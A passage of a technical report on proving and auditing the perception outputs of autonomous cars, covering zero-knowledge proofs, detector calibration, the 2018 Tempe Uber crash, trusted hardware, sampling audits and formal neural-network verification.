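A receiver also has to check the value of SAFE separately, because a proof that SAFE equals 0 is just as valid as a proof that it equals 1. The workflow that Hasan and colleagues describe accepts a message once the signature and the proof pass. This may be sensible for a sign's location, which is useful to the car behind even if the leading car is too close to the sign. But it would be dangerous if a programmer took "accepted" to mean "safe".

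### Missed objects

Correcting the circuit would solve the problem of low scores, but not the problem of undetected objects. The proof is attached to a message, and a car sends no message about a cyclist it has not detected. The absence of a message could therefore mean that the road is clear, that the other car failed to detect the cyclist, or that no car in the area has a suitable radio.

False alarms are easier to notice than misses. If a car brakes for an imaginary sign, a passenger can report it and an engineer can investigate. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that a miss "leaves no trace at run time".

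Misses are common when conditions are poor. Taylor and colleagues tested YOLOv8x, a general-purpose camera detector, on two sets of driving images without retraining it. For each set of conditions, they chose a score threshold to keep the average share of missed objects within 20%. With a threshold chosen on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold brought the misses back within 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

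Lowering the score threshold cannot recover every object, because a rule about scores cannot catch an object that has no score. Between 11% and 18% of objects matched none of the detector's boxes, even at a threshold of 0.001. A production car would probably do better, since its manufacturer trains the network for driving and combines the camera with other sensors and earlier frames.

The choice of threshold also implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. Taylor and colleagues describe this with a number λ, the number of false alarms that a designer would accept to avoid one miss. Suppose a box has probability *p* of containing a real object. Keeping it costs 1 − *p* false alarms on average, and dropping it costs the equivalent of λ*p*. The designer should keep the box if

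1 − *p* ≤ λ*p*, which is the same as *p* ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the car should keep every box with a probability of at least 0.09. A threshold of 0.75 implies that a miss is only a third as bad as a false alarm (λ = 1/3). That could be reasonable for a broadcast, because one false warning might make many cars brake, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether the sending car itself should brake. An authority might therefore want one threshold for messages and a much lower one for the car's own driving.

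A rule that covered missed objects would need a measure of whether a stretch of road that looks empty is empty, and ordinary detectors do not provide one. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, explain that detectors score the boxes they output but give no probability that the area outside the boxes is free of obstacles. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) notes that detection models do not explicitly predict a background probability by default.

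Riedlinger and colleagues built a detector that estimates the probability that a region is empty. For every pixel, their network estimates the density of object centres. Adding up these values over a region gives Λ, the expected number of objects in it. Under their statistical model, a Poisson process, the probability that the region contains no objects is e^(−Λ). If Λ is 0.05, for example, the region is empty with a probability of about 95%. A circuit could easily compare Λ with a limit. The car would still supply Λ, so this check would help more with honest mistakes than with deliberate falsification.

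The second case study in Hermes' Seal comes closer to testing for missed objects. The authority issues a set of test images in which it knows every object, and the car proves that its detections match enough of them. The car must also find every object the authority has marked as critical to safety. In a trial with five images and 20 objects, the model produced 16 detections, 15 of them correct. The model missed one of the five critical objects, so the circuit returned a fail.

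This test can reveal misses because the correct answers come from the authority instead of the car. However, those answers are among the circuit's public inputs, and the car needs all the inputs to make its proof, so a car programmed to cheat could submit the answers as its own detections. The authority could make this harder by releasing the answers only after the car has committed to its detections. Even then, the test would measure performance only on the chosen images, and a car that passed could still miss a cyclist in later driving.

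### What a confidence score means

The stop-sign rule depends on a score of at least 0.75. A score of 0.75 means a 75% chance that the sign is real only if the detector is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that have to work in unfamiliar conditions, gives the example of a calibrated detector whose predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

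The usual way of producing scores does not guarantee that they match how often the network is right. Many networks use the softmax function, which takes the network's raw output for each class, raises *e* to that power and divides by the total over all classes. Raw outputs of 3, 1 and 0 give the first class a score of 84%. Doubling all three would raise that score to 98%, but the network would still pick the same class and be right equally often. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that such scores obey the basic rules of probability but need not match the network's accuracy. In its example, a network that decides whether an image contains a vehicle gave scores too close to 0 and 1.

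Riedlinger and colleagues note that networks tend to be overconfident because the usual training objective mainly rewards them for classifying correctly.

The size of the error depends on the detector. Researchers often measure it by sorting detections into groups with similar scores, finding the gap in each group between the average score and the share of detections that were correct, and averaging the gaps. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports an average gap of 20 percentage points for the detector Faster R-CNN in clear weather and 28 in rain. The YOLO detectors in the same study had low errors in every type of weather.

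Engineers can correct a detector's scores after training by comparing them with the results on labelled images. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* found that this brings scores significantly closer to the true chance of being correct. But a correction for one set of conditions may not suit another. Taylor and colleagues fitted a second model that turns the detector's outputs into probabilities. Its calibration error was 0.11 percentage points on images similar to those they had fitted it on. In a different set of images, taken in fog, about 17% of the boxes given a probability near 9% contained real objects. These probabilities were too low, so a car that relied on them would have discarded real objects too readily.

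Some newer methods adjust the correction while the detector runs. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) measures how far the detector's internal values are from those it produced on familiar data. It reports better calibration than standard methods on normal and artificially degraded camera and lidar data. Such methods could make thresholds more meaningful, but a regulator would have to require them.

Hermes' Seal is deliberately independent of the detector, which makes calibration more important. A score of 0.75 may mean a 75% chance that the sign is real from one manufacturer and a 55% chance from another, but the rule treats them as equal. A manufacturer could also raise its scores without improving its detector. If it took the square root of each score, for example, a 0.60 would become 0.77 and pass. The circuit cannot detect the change, and the manufacturer might argue that the change is allowed,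 because the rule does not define what a score is.

Vassilev and colleagues chose 0.75 for the average of five detectors in one stopping scenario, and they write that it is not meant as a universal safety benchmark. An authority could partly address the problem by defining the score as a calibrated probability and testing each detector in fog, rain and darkness. Manufacturers would then have to repeat the test whenever they updated the network, which would remove some of the convenience of a rule that doesn't depend on the network.

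Scores can also change abruptly while the object stays the same. In a second real test, Vassilev and colleagues drove toward the partly hidden sign at about 10 mph. The average score passed 0.75 at 28 m and stayed high until about 12 m. At 10 m it fell from about 0.85 to 0.15, then recovered by 7 m. Under the written rule, the car could have proved SAFE = 1 at 12 m but not at 10 m, although a real sign was in front of it the whole time.

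Agreement between detectors is not a reliable safeguard either. In the 25 mph test, none of the five detected the sign. Their designs differed, but the researchers used versions trained on the same general set of images, which may have given them similar weaknesses.

A calibrated detector will still sometimes assign the wrong class with high confidence. If it is right about 90% of the detections it scores at 0.90, it is wrong about the other 10%, which might include a red advertisement labelled as a stop sign. That detection has the class number for a stop sign and a score above the threshold, so a car could make a valid proof about the advertisement.

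### Tracking, planning and the Tempe crash

A car can detect an object early enough to avoid it and still hit it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done.

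The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. At that speed, the car was roughly 110 m away from her, more than twice the stopping distance of about 46 m given by the formula used for the stop sign.

The software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then several times as a vehicle or an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or continue along the neighbouring lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

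The software detected 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second then, because false alarms had been causing unnecessary hard braking. The car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before the impact and hit her at 39 mph.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the safety driver had been looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. The software failures matter here because they happened after the sensors had detected an object, and a proof about single detections would have missed most of them.

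Suppose the car had been proving a rule like the one for stop signs, applied to any detected object. Until Herzberg came within 46 m, about 2.3 seconds before the impact, the car could have proved that it had detected an object and was far enough from it to stop. A rule that required the car to brake for every object within 46 m might have saved her, but it would be unusable in normal traffic, where cars in the next lane are often much closer. A practical rule would have to depend on whether the object was going to enter the car's path. The car would get this from its own prediction, which was wrong until the last moments.

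Tracking can fail even when the classes are correct. In the Autoware simulation described earlier, the tracker lost the history of vehicles it had briefly dropped, much as Uber's software did when it reclassified an object. Each detection in such a sequence could still satisfy a rule about scores and distances.

A rule that covered several frames could catch some of these failures. For example, it might return 0 if an object's class changed more than twice in two seconds. Hasan and colleagues list proofs over time among their future work. The circuit would need a copy of its checks for every frame, and a record of which detections belonged to the same object. In the current design that record would come from the tracker, so if the tracker recorded one pedestrian as three new objects, the circuit would receive three short histories, none of which broke the rule. The one-second delay before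 braking would need a rule about the car's actions instead, because the perception software had already identified the danger by then.

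## Linking the output to the sensor and the model

Hermes' Seal cannot rule out an invented score. Hasan and colleagues suggest adding proof of execution later to tie the score to a real camera frame and network. They expect this to need a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the main operating system and that can sign statements about what it ran. Malware that controls the operating system cannot use the signing key.

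Proof of execution has to work while the car drives. The car can instead commit to its data during the drive and let an auditor check a sample later, which takes less computation.

### From a camera reading to a signed result

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, built the whole chain on a small scale. Their device is a microcontroller that receives camera images and classifies them with a 76 KB network. Arm TrustZone divides the chip into a "secure world", which holds the signing key, and a "normal world", which runs all ordinary software.

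The manufacturer first installs a program that contains the camera driver and the network code, together with the network's weights. It stores a hash of the package in the secure world. Each result then takes five steps:

1. The secure world checks that the program and weights match the stored hash and locks the memory that holds them. It does this once per session.
2. It receives a signed request containing a counter value, and rejects any value that it has already used.
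3. It turns off interrupts, so that no other software can run, and starts the program. The program reads an image from the camera and immediately runs the network on it.
4. When the program finishes, the secure world erases its working memory and locks the program again.
5. It signs a statement that names the program, the model, the counter value and the output.

The verifier checks the signature and compares the program and model with the expected ones, without access to the image. If someone resets the device partway through, the secure world does not produce a signature.

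| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Inference without protection | 1,160.93 ms |
| Inference with protection | 1,161.76 ms |
| Signing the result | 230.38 ms |
| Preparing the program, once per session | 76.57 ms |

Kiri and colleagues report an overhead of 0.83 ms, or 0.07%. This excludes the time to sign the result, because their baseline would also have to sign its results. Compared with ordinary unsigned inference, the overhead is about 231 ms, or 20%. A car's computer should sign much faster than a microcontroller, but no timings for the whole chain on a car chip appear to have been published.

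Turning off interrupts is also harder to accept in a car, because the microcontroller does nothing else for 1.16 seconds, and a car at 30 mph would travel about 16 m in that time. A car's computer has many processor cores and could dedicate one to the protected program, but it would then need another way to keep software on the other cores from interfering.

### The age of the evidence

Many systems use a simpler method, remote attestation, which shows what software is installed but not what it computes. The processor hashes the software as it loads, then signs the result with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. If a car did this at startup, then an hour later the signed report would still describe the software that was loaded, even if an attacker had since taken over that software.

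*Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies how old such evidence can be. In the test system, an emergency vehicle asks a roadside computer to change a traffic light. The computer has to show that nobody has tampered with its software, and it renews this evidence at regular intervals. It grants the request only if the evidence is valid and recent enough, and the decision comes before the vehicle arrives.

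Suppose the vehicle is 100 m away and travelling at 20 m/s, so it will arrive in 5 seconds. The latest evidence is 4 seconds old and the decision takes 1.5 seconds. The computer decides in time, but by then the evidence is 5.5 seconds old. Nikou and colleagues set the age limit equal to the time available, here 5 seconds, so the computer rejects the evidence. With timings measured on real hardware, the evidence was usable in about three quarters of the situations they examined and too old in the rest.

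VECODI avoids this problem by producing new evidence for each result. However, its verifier supplies a new counter value each time, and a car that broadcasts to strangers cannot wait for each of them to send one. The car could instead use a clock inside the protected area, which would also prevent a dishonest owner from putting future timestamps on messages.

### Signed camera frames

The VECODI program reads directly from the camera connection, so malware cannot replace the image in memory. Someone could still unplug the camera and connect a device that plays a recording. Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks of this kind.

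A camera that authenticates its own frames would make the swap harder. NVIDIA (2025) lists camera authentication among the features of DriveOS 7.0.3.0, the operating software for its Thor car chip. The software also checks that messages are genuine and in order, and reports dropped, frozen and delayed frames.

The method of authentication affects who can rely on it. With a message authentication code, the camera and the car's computer share a secret key, which the camera uses to compute a short tag for each frame. The computer can check the tag, but it could also have made the tag itself, so the tag doesn't prove to an outsider that the frame came from the camera. With a digital signature, only the camera holds the signing key, so a regulator could verify the frame's origin without trusting the computer. NVIDIA does not specify in its list which method DriveOS uses.

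The chain must also include every change to the frame before it reaches the network. If the camera signs raw data, the hash of the resized image will not match the signed hash, so the protected program must either resize the image itself or supervise the software that does.

A signature shows which camera produced a frame, but not whether the scene was real. If someone holds a printed stop sign in front of the lens, the camera signs the picture like any other. Signing frames does not help with a false satellite position either. The positioning data would also have to be authenticated.

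### Networks that run outside the protected area

The largest gap in the chain is the network itself. A car's perception networks run on a graphics processor (GPU) or another accelerator, and Kiri and colleagues note that the normal world usually controls these processors. The protected area can sign the GPU's output but cannot check how the GPU produced it.

Moving the network into the protected area would mean giving up the accelerator. Memory is also limited. Hasan and colleagues mention OP-TEE, a trusted execution environment that is described in NVIDIA's *OP-TEE* documentation and available on Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots. Its protected memory is 80 MB by default, according to a reply to somnus2021 in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Does OP-TEE on Jetson Thor support hardware-accelerated encryption and decryption?* That would hold fewer than 13 uncompressed camera frames,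 even with no software in it.

The protected side also has to wait for ordinary software to call it, as NVIDIA explains. Malware could block these calls, and the car would then produce no signed results. A verifier would have to treat missing results as a failure.

Some data-centre GPUs can extend the protected area to the accelerator, which NVIDIA calls confidential computing. Car chips do not seem to offer this yet. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, Jetson Thor does not seem to support the feature, which is only for separate graphics cards. The car version of Thor also has its GPU built into the main chip, according to a December presentation by NVIDIA (2025), so the same limit probably applies. This affects a large part of the industry, as NVIDIA's *Take It for a Spin* lists BYD, Volvo Cars, Aurora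 and Nuro among the companies that use the car version.

Arm, whose processor designs many chip companies use, may be closer to a solution. Its *Built-In Security for AI-Powered Automotive Futures* advertises a design for cars with software attestation, sensor authentication and an isolated environment for AI computing. It gives no measurements, and carmakers would have to wait for chips based on the design.

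### Watching the GPU from outside

A trusted program can also monitor a GPU that has no protected area. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Jetson Orin Nano, an older robot computer. The software intercepts each job the main program sends to the GPU, hashes the job's code and records which part of the main program sent it. This could expose an attacker who replaced an obstacle detector with another approved model that nearly always reports a clear road.

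The software also adds instructions that record the path the GPU takes through the code, so that a verifier can compare it with a map of permitted paths. GPU threads run in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together, so one record can cover a whole group.

The slowdown depends on how detailed the record is. Recording every function that the GPU entered made eight networks 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. Recording every block of instructions made them 15.5 to 120 times slower, and the small detector YOLOv3-Tiny produced only one result every 4.5 seconds. With function-level recording, the image classifier VGG-19 processed 101.5 images a second. By comparison, a 192-core server took 20.6 seconds to prove one full inference of VGG16, a slightly smaller network.

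WarpGuard provides much weaker evidence than such a proof. Lindenmeier and colleagues trust the operating system and the GPU driver. They store the records in GPU memory, where malicious GPU code could alter them before the main processor collects them. In their prototype, a person also has to check whether the right jobs ran.

More importantly for perception, the hash covers the GPU's instructions but not the network's weights, which are data. If a car loaded the weights of an older version of the same network, the instructions, and therefore the hash, should stay the same. To rule this out, the trusted program would also have to hash the weights in GPU memory and prevent changes to them until the network finished running.

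### Trusting hardware or mathematics

Proof of execution takes far less computation than a full-inference proof because the processor computes the result in the ordinary way and then produces an attestation of it. However, its users have to trust more people and components.

| | Proof of execution in protected hardware | Full-inference proof |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to trust | Chip manufacturer and authors of the protected software | Authors of the circuit, and with Groth16 whoever ran the setup |
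| GPU | The GPU and its driver, unless the protected area includes them | May be faulty or malicious |
| An owner who opens up the chip | Could forge results by extracting the signing key | Still cannot prove a false result |
| Source of the frame | Needs an authenticated camera | Needs an authenticated camera |

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of attestation depends on the hardware design, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer's attestation service. Outsiders may find the hardware difficult to inspect. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) studied NVIDIA's data-centre system, in which only one component was open source, and had to speculate about how some of the others worked.

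Physical access is a particular concern for cars, because a dishonest owner can work on the hardware for years. *TENNOR* (2026) notes that trusted execution environments do not defend against most side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from information such as patterns of memory access. An attacker who extracted a signing key this way could sign invented detections. If each car had a different key, the damage would be limited to that car, although a flaw in the chip's design could expose every car that uses the chip. By comparison, a leaked Groth16 setup secret would allow anyone to forge proofs for that circuit.

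Proof of execution would fit into Hermes' Seal with little change. The circuit already shows that the score it tests is the committed one. If the protected area computed that commitment from the network's real output and signed it, the receiver would know the score had not been invented. The protected area would also have to sign the object's class and location, which the stop-sign commitment does not include.

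However, a receiver that trusts the protected area hardly needs the zero-knowledge proof, because the protected area could compare the score with the threshold itself and sign only the result. This would also keep the score secret.

### Checking a random sample after the drive

An audit repeats the computation on another machine, which avoids having to protect the GPU. For each result, the car commits to the camera frame, the model, the output and anything else that affected the output, such as the tracker's record of earlier frames. The commitments in Hermes' Seal would need extending to cover the frame and the model.

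The car has to send its commitments to someone else promptly, or someone could rewrite them all after a crash. It can send just 32 bytes for each minute of driving by hashing the commitments in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until one hash remains. At ten results a second, that hash commits the car to all 600 results from the minute. To let someone check one result later, the car reveals the data behind it and about ten of the intermediate hashes.

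The auditor then picks results at random. The choice must come after the commitments, because if the frames to be checked were known in advance, the car could be programmed to follow the rules only on those frames. If the car cannot produce a chosen frame, the auditor should count that frame as faulty.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the frames is faulty. One random frame is sound with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* random frames are all sound with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one faulty frame is therefore

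1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of frames are faulty, 3,000 samples have a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one faulty frame. The table shows how many samples the auditor needs for other rates. It assumes re-running a frame takes 0.1 seconds and a full-inference proof takes 20.6 seconds, as it does for VGG16.

| Faulty frames | Samples for a 95% chance | Time to re-run | Time to prove |
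|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 30 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 minutes | 17 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 50 minutes | 7 days |

The number of frames an auditor needs to sample does not depend on how many cars there are or how far they have driven, provided that the auditor draws them at random from all the cars' frames. If one car in a thousand always runs the wrong model, and all the cars drive equally far, a sample of 3,000 frames has a 95% chance of including at least one frame from a car running the wrong model.

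Sampling is much less useful for brief faults. A sample of 3,000 from an hour's 36,000 results has only an 8% chance of including any particular frame. A fault that lasts two seconds affects 20 frames, and the sample has about an 82% chance of including at least one of them. Someone also has to look at the frame to find a missed cyclist, because the declared network will miss the cyclist again when it is re-run. If reviewers recognise only half of the faults they see, the auditor needs twice as many samples.

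The car would also need to store the frames. Uncompressed frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels take up about 224 GB per camera for each hour of driving. Ordinary video compression would reduce this, but it changes the pixels and may change the result. If the auditor chose the sample at the end of each minute, the car could delete the other frames and keep about 19 GB an hour.

The auditor also needs access to the model. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) points out that independent re-testing may be infeasible when a company cannot share its model or data, and that audits based on the company's own documents risk selective reporting. A regulator could re-run the frames at the manufacturer's premises. Alternatively, the manufacturer could make full-inference proofs for the sampled frames, which would take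 hours instead of minutes but keep the model secret.

### Why a second computer may disagree

A car that reports its output accurately can still fail an exact comparison because computers round the results of decimal arithmetic. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

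Real processors keep more digits, but a network adds up millions of products, and a GPU divides the additions among thousands of threads. Different GPUs may add the products in different orders. Lindenmeier and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's software translates GPU programs into instructions for the specific chip, so different GPUs also run different machine code.

The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the result when a score is close to a threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, the stop sign might score 0.7501 in the car but 0.7499 in the laboratory, where it would disappear from the list of reliable detections. When two overlapping boxes have nearly equal scores, a small change can also decide which one the software deletes.

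The auditor could accept small differences, for example any score within 0.001 of the original. A car could then misreport its scores by up to that amount without detection, which would matter only for scores very close to a threshold. Comparing scores before thresholds are applied would avoid most false accusations.

A stricter solution is to re-run the frame on the same type of chip with the same software and settings, although the results of some GPU operations can vary even between two runs on one machine. Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because the order of addition does not affect the total, as long as nothing overflows. If the car used an integer version of its network, a correct re-run would match the car's output exactly, and so would a full-inference proof of the same version.

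### A test on five images

Re-running a frame shows whether the declared model produced the output, but not whether that model is accurate. The second Hermes' Seal case study tests accuracy on images issued by the authority, while keeping the car's detections secret.

A detection counts as correct if it has the right class, a high enough score and enough overlap with the true box. The circuit counts the correct detections and checks them against targets for precision, the share of the car's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of the true objects that the car finds.

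In the five-image trial described earlier, 15 of the model's 16 detections were correct and there were 20 objects to find, so its overall precision was 94% and its recall was 75%. The model failed because it found only four of the five critical objects. With the graphics card, the computer took 33 ms to prepare the values, 54 ms to make the proof and 20 ms to check it. Checking the proof for the stop-sign rule took only 1 ms. Checking probably took longer in this trial because the list of true objects is public and the verifier has to process it.

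Five images can demonstrate the circuit, but they are too few to judge a detector. A model that misses 20% of critical objects would still find five out of five about a third of the time. By the sampling formula, a model would have to find 299 randomly chosen objects without a miss before an authority could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%.

Even a pass on a large test would not show that the same model drives the car. The circuit contains no network, and its inputs do not identify one. It checks the hash of the image set, but it does not link those images to the detections, which the car supplies. A manufacturer could process the images with a much larger network in a data centre, or pay people to draw the boxes, and then use a smaller network on the road.

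The manufacturer could close this gap by committing to one model before the test. Full-inference proofs or proofs of execution would then have to show that this model produced both the test results and the detections on the road.

### Models that pass the test and fail elsewhere

Linking an output to the right model does not establish that the model's test result applies to other images. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that use cryptographic proofs to certify a secret model. It shows that a company with advance knowledge of the test data can pass with a bad model, even if it has to use the same model afterwards.

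A company can make a model score well on the audit data but poorly on new data by constructing special training data. It then trains the model in the normal way, so a proof of honest training would not expose the attack. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and less than 30% on new samples from the same source. Standard statistical comparisons between the training and audit data did not reveal the attack.

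Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several of those six describe the audit in too little detail for a firm conclusion, but suggest using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable. The cryptography in these schemes still proves how a model performed on one dataset, but people may wrongly assume the result applies more widely.

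A carmaker has little reason to build a detector that fails on 70% of new images, but its interests can differ from a regulator's. The regulator may want very few missed pedestrians, while the carmaker may want fewer false alarms, because they cause unpleasant braking. The carmaker could tune the model to flag pedestrians more readily on the known test images than elsewhere. Engineers could create a similar gap without dishonesty if they kept adjusting a model until it passed the same test.

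The remedy is to test on data that is independent of the model. The company commits to its model before the authority draws new images, and the authority should not reuse images the company has seen. Hasan and colleagues suggest issuing image sets periodically, which would fit this approach if each set were new. But their circuit listing includes the image set as a constant, so each new set would need a new circuit and new keys. Making the hash of the images an ordinary public input would avoid this.

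### What a late check can still do

After a crash, investigators can open every commitment from the last ten seconds, about 100 frames, rather than a random sample. Full-inference proofs for all of them would take about 34 minutes at the VGG16 rate. If the declared network missed the cyclist, investigators would turn to the manufacturer. If the network detected the cyclist but the committed output left the detection out, they would look for a fault or tampering in the software. Signed frames would also help show whether somebody had replaced the camera's images.

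The prospect of an audit can deter deliberate and persistent cheating. If an operator runs an unapproved network all the time, an auditor could detect it from almost any sampled frame, as long as the network's results differ noticeably from those of the approved one. Audits have less deterrent effect on accidental faults, because nobody chooses to cause them, but finding a fault early still lets the manufacturer correct it before it affects more cars. If each of 1,000 cars drives an hour a day and the auditor checks the results every night, a faulty update can affect up to 1,000 hours of driving before anyone notices it.

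The audit begins after the drive is over, so it cannot help the car approaching the stop sign. At 30 mph, that car needs about 2.8 seconds to stop, including the one-second reaction time.

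## Proving properties before release

While a car is still in development, its manufacturer can spend hours on a single proof. Formal verification proves how a network behaves on every input in a defined set, so a proof's value on the road depends mainly on how much the set contains.

### Proof, counterexample or no answer

An engineer chooses a network *f*, a set of inputs *D* and a set of acceptable outputs *S*. A verification tool then tries to show that *f*(*x*) is in *S* for every *x* in *D*.

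*D* could contain one photograph of a stop sign and every image that differs from it by at most two levels out of 255 in each colour value. *S* could contain every output that includes a stop sign with a score of at least 0.75. The tool may find a proof, find a counterexample (an image in *D* whose output is not in *S*), or run out of time before finding either.

Many tools look for a counterexample first, because anyone with the network can confirm one by running the network on it. A common method is projected gradient descent, which calculates how to change each pixel to lower the score, takes a small step in that direction, pulls any pixel that has left the permitted range back into it, and repeats. If the search fails, a counterexample may still exist, so the tool has to reason about the whole set of permitted inputs at once.

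### Bounds and splits

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how this reasoning works. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1 and the output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method calculates the range of each neuron's output from the range of its inputs. Each ReLU receives a number between −1 and 1 and so outputs a number between 0 and 1, which gives a range of 0 to 2 for their sum. This range is too wide to prove the property. The true range is 0 to 1 because one of the two neurons always outputs zero, but the method allows both to output 1 at once.

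Splitting the problem at zero fixes this. If *x* is between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−*x*) is zero, so *y* is between 0 and 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, ReLU(*x*) is zero and ReLU(−*x*) is between 0 and 1, so *y* is again between 0 and 1. The two halves cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1.

A tool can sometimes avoid the split by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a number. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines gives

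*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (1 − *x*)/2 = 1.

The *x* cancels, so the lines keep the information that one neuron falls as the other rises. The lower bound depends on which lines the tool chooses. For any slopes *a* and *b* from 0 to 1, ReLU(*x*) is at least *ax* and ReLU(−*x*) is at least −*bx*, so *y* is at least (*a* − *b*)*x*. Equal slopes give the correct bound of 0, but slopes of 1 and 0 give a bound of −1. Good tools adjust the slopes automatically to tighten the bound.

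In a deep network, small errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer, so the tool usually also has to split the problem on uncertain neurons, whose input could be positive or negative. Each split creates two smaller problems in which that neuron behaves as a linear function. Ten uncertain neurons can lead to 1,024 combinations, and 50 can lead to about 10¹⁵, which would take 36 years to check at a million a second. If only 1% of the 47,104 ReLUs that ResNet18 applies to a 32 × 32 image were uncertain, there would be up to about 10¹⁴² combinations.

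Branch and bound avoids most of them. After each split, the tool recalculates the bounds for both halves and stops splitting any half where the bounds already prove the property. The best-performing tools combine this method with straight-line bounds and run both on graphics processors, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

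### Why no tool is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verification tool Reluplex in 2017, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method always finds a solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, although checking a proposed solution is quick.

One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, helps to show why. It turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle might combine many conditions such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron can calculate ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*), which equals 1 only when A and B are false and C is true, the one combination that breaks the condition. A sum of such neurons is zero exactly when every condition holds. Other neurons can rule out inputs such as 0.5, since *a* − ReLU(2*a* − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 but positive in between.

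The engineer then asks the tool to prove that no input makes both sums zero. Any counterexample solves the puzzle, and a proof shows that the puzzle has no solution. A tool that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind.

This result applies to the hardest cases, and many real cases are easier. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which had up to 100 variables.

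### Image networks in the competitions

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. The organisers run the tools on cloud computers of equal cost, and the rules allow at most six hours in total for each benchmark. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, which won overall in both years. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The time limits are 2026 averages per case.

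| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that can vary | Time limit | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCTSDB YOLO (traffic signs) | 100,000 | 2 | 6 minutes | 39 of 39 | 39 of 39 |
| YOLO (objects) | Not stated | 8,112 | 5 minutes | 61 of 72 | 66 of 72 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 minutes | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
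| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The second YOLO benchmark's description gives an input of 52 × 52 pixels in three colours, or 8,112 values. The summary tables in both reports instead list between 1 and 308 inputs, which is probably a copying error because the row for a set of database networks has the same figures.

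A solved case may be a proof or a counterexample. For CCTSDB YOLO, the tools found 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples each year, so the network failed most of the tests. Every solved case for the traffic sign classifiers was a counterexample. The 66 solved cases for the other YOLO network were all proofs.

The perfect score on CCTSDB YOLO is also due in large part to its two-dimensional input. An image has thousands of colour values, but they may all depend on a few numbers. If an engineer asks only about changes in overall brightness, for example, one number determines the whole image. A tool can divide the ranges of two such numbers into 100 parts each and examine all 10,000 resulting regions, but even halving the ranges of 8,112 independent values would give 2⁸¹¹² regions.

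Verification can be feasible even for a large network such as VGG16. The VGG16 test cases range from changing a single pixel to changing every colour value in the image. The difficulty depends on how many neurons the permitted changes make uncertain, as well as on the number of parameters.

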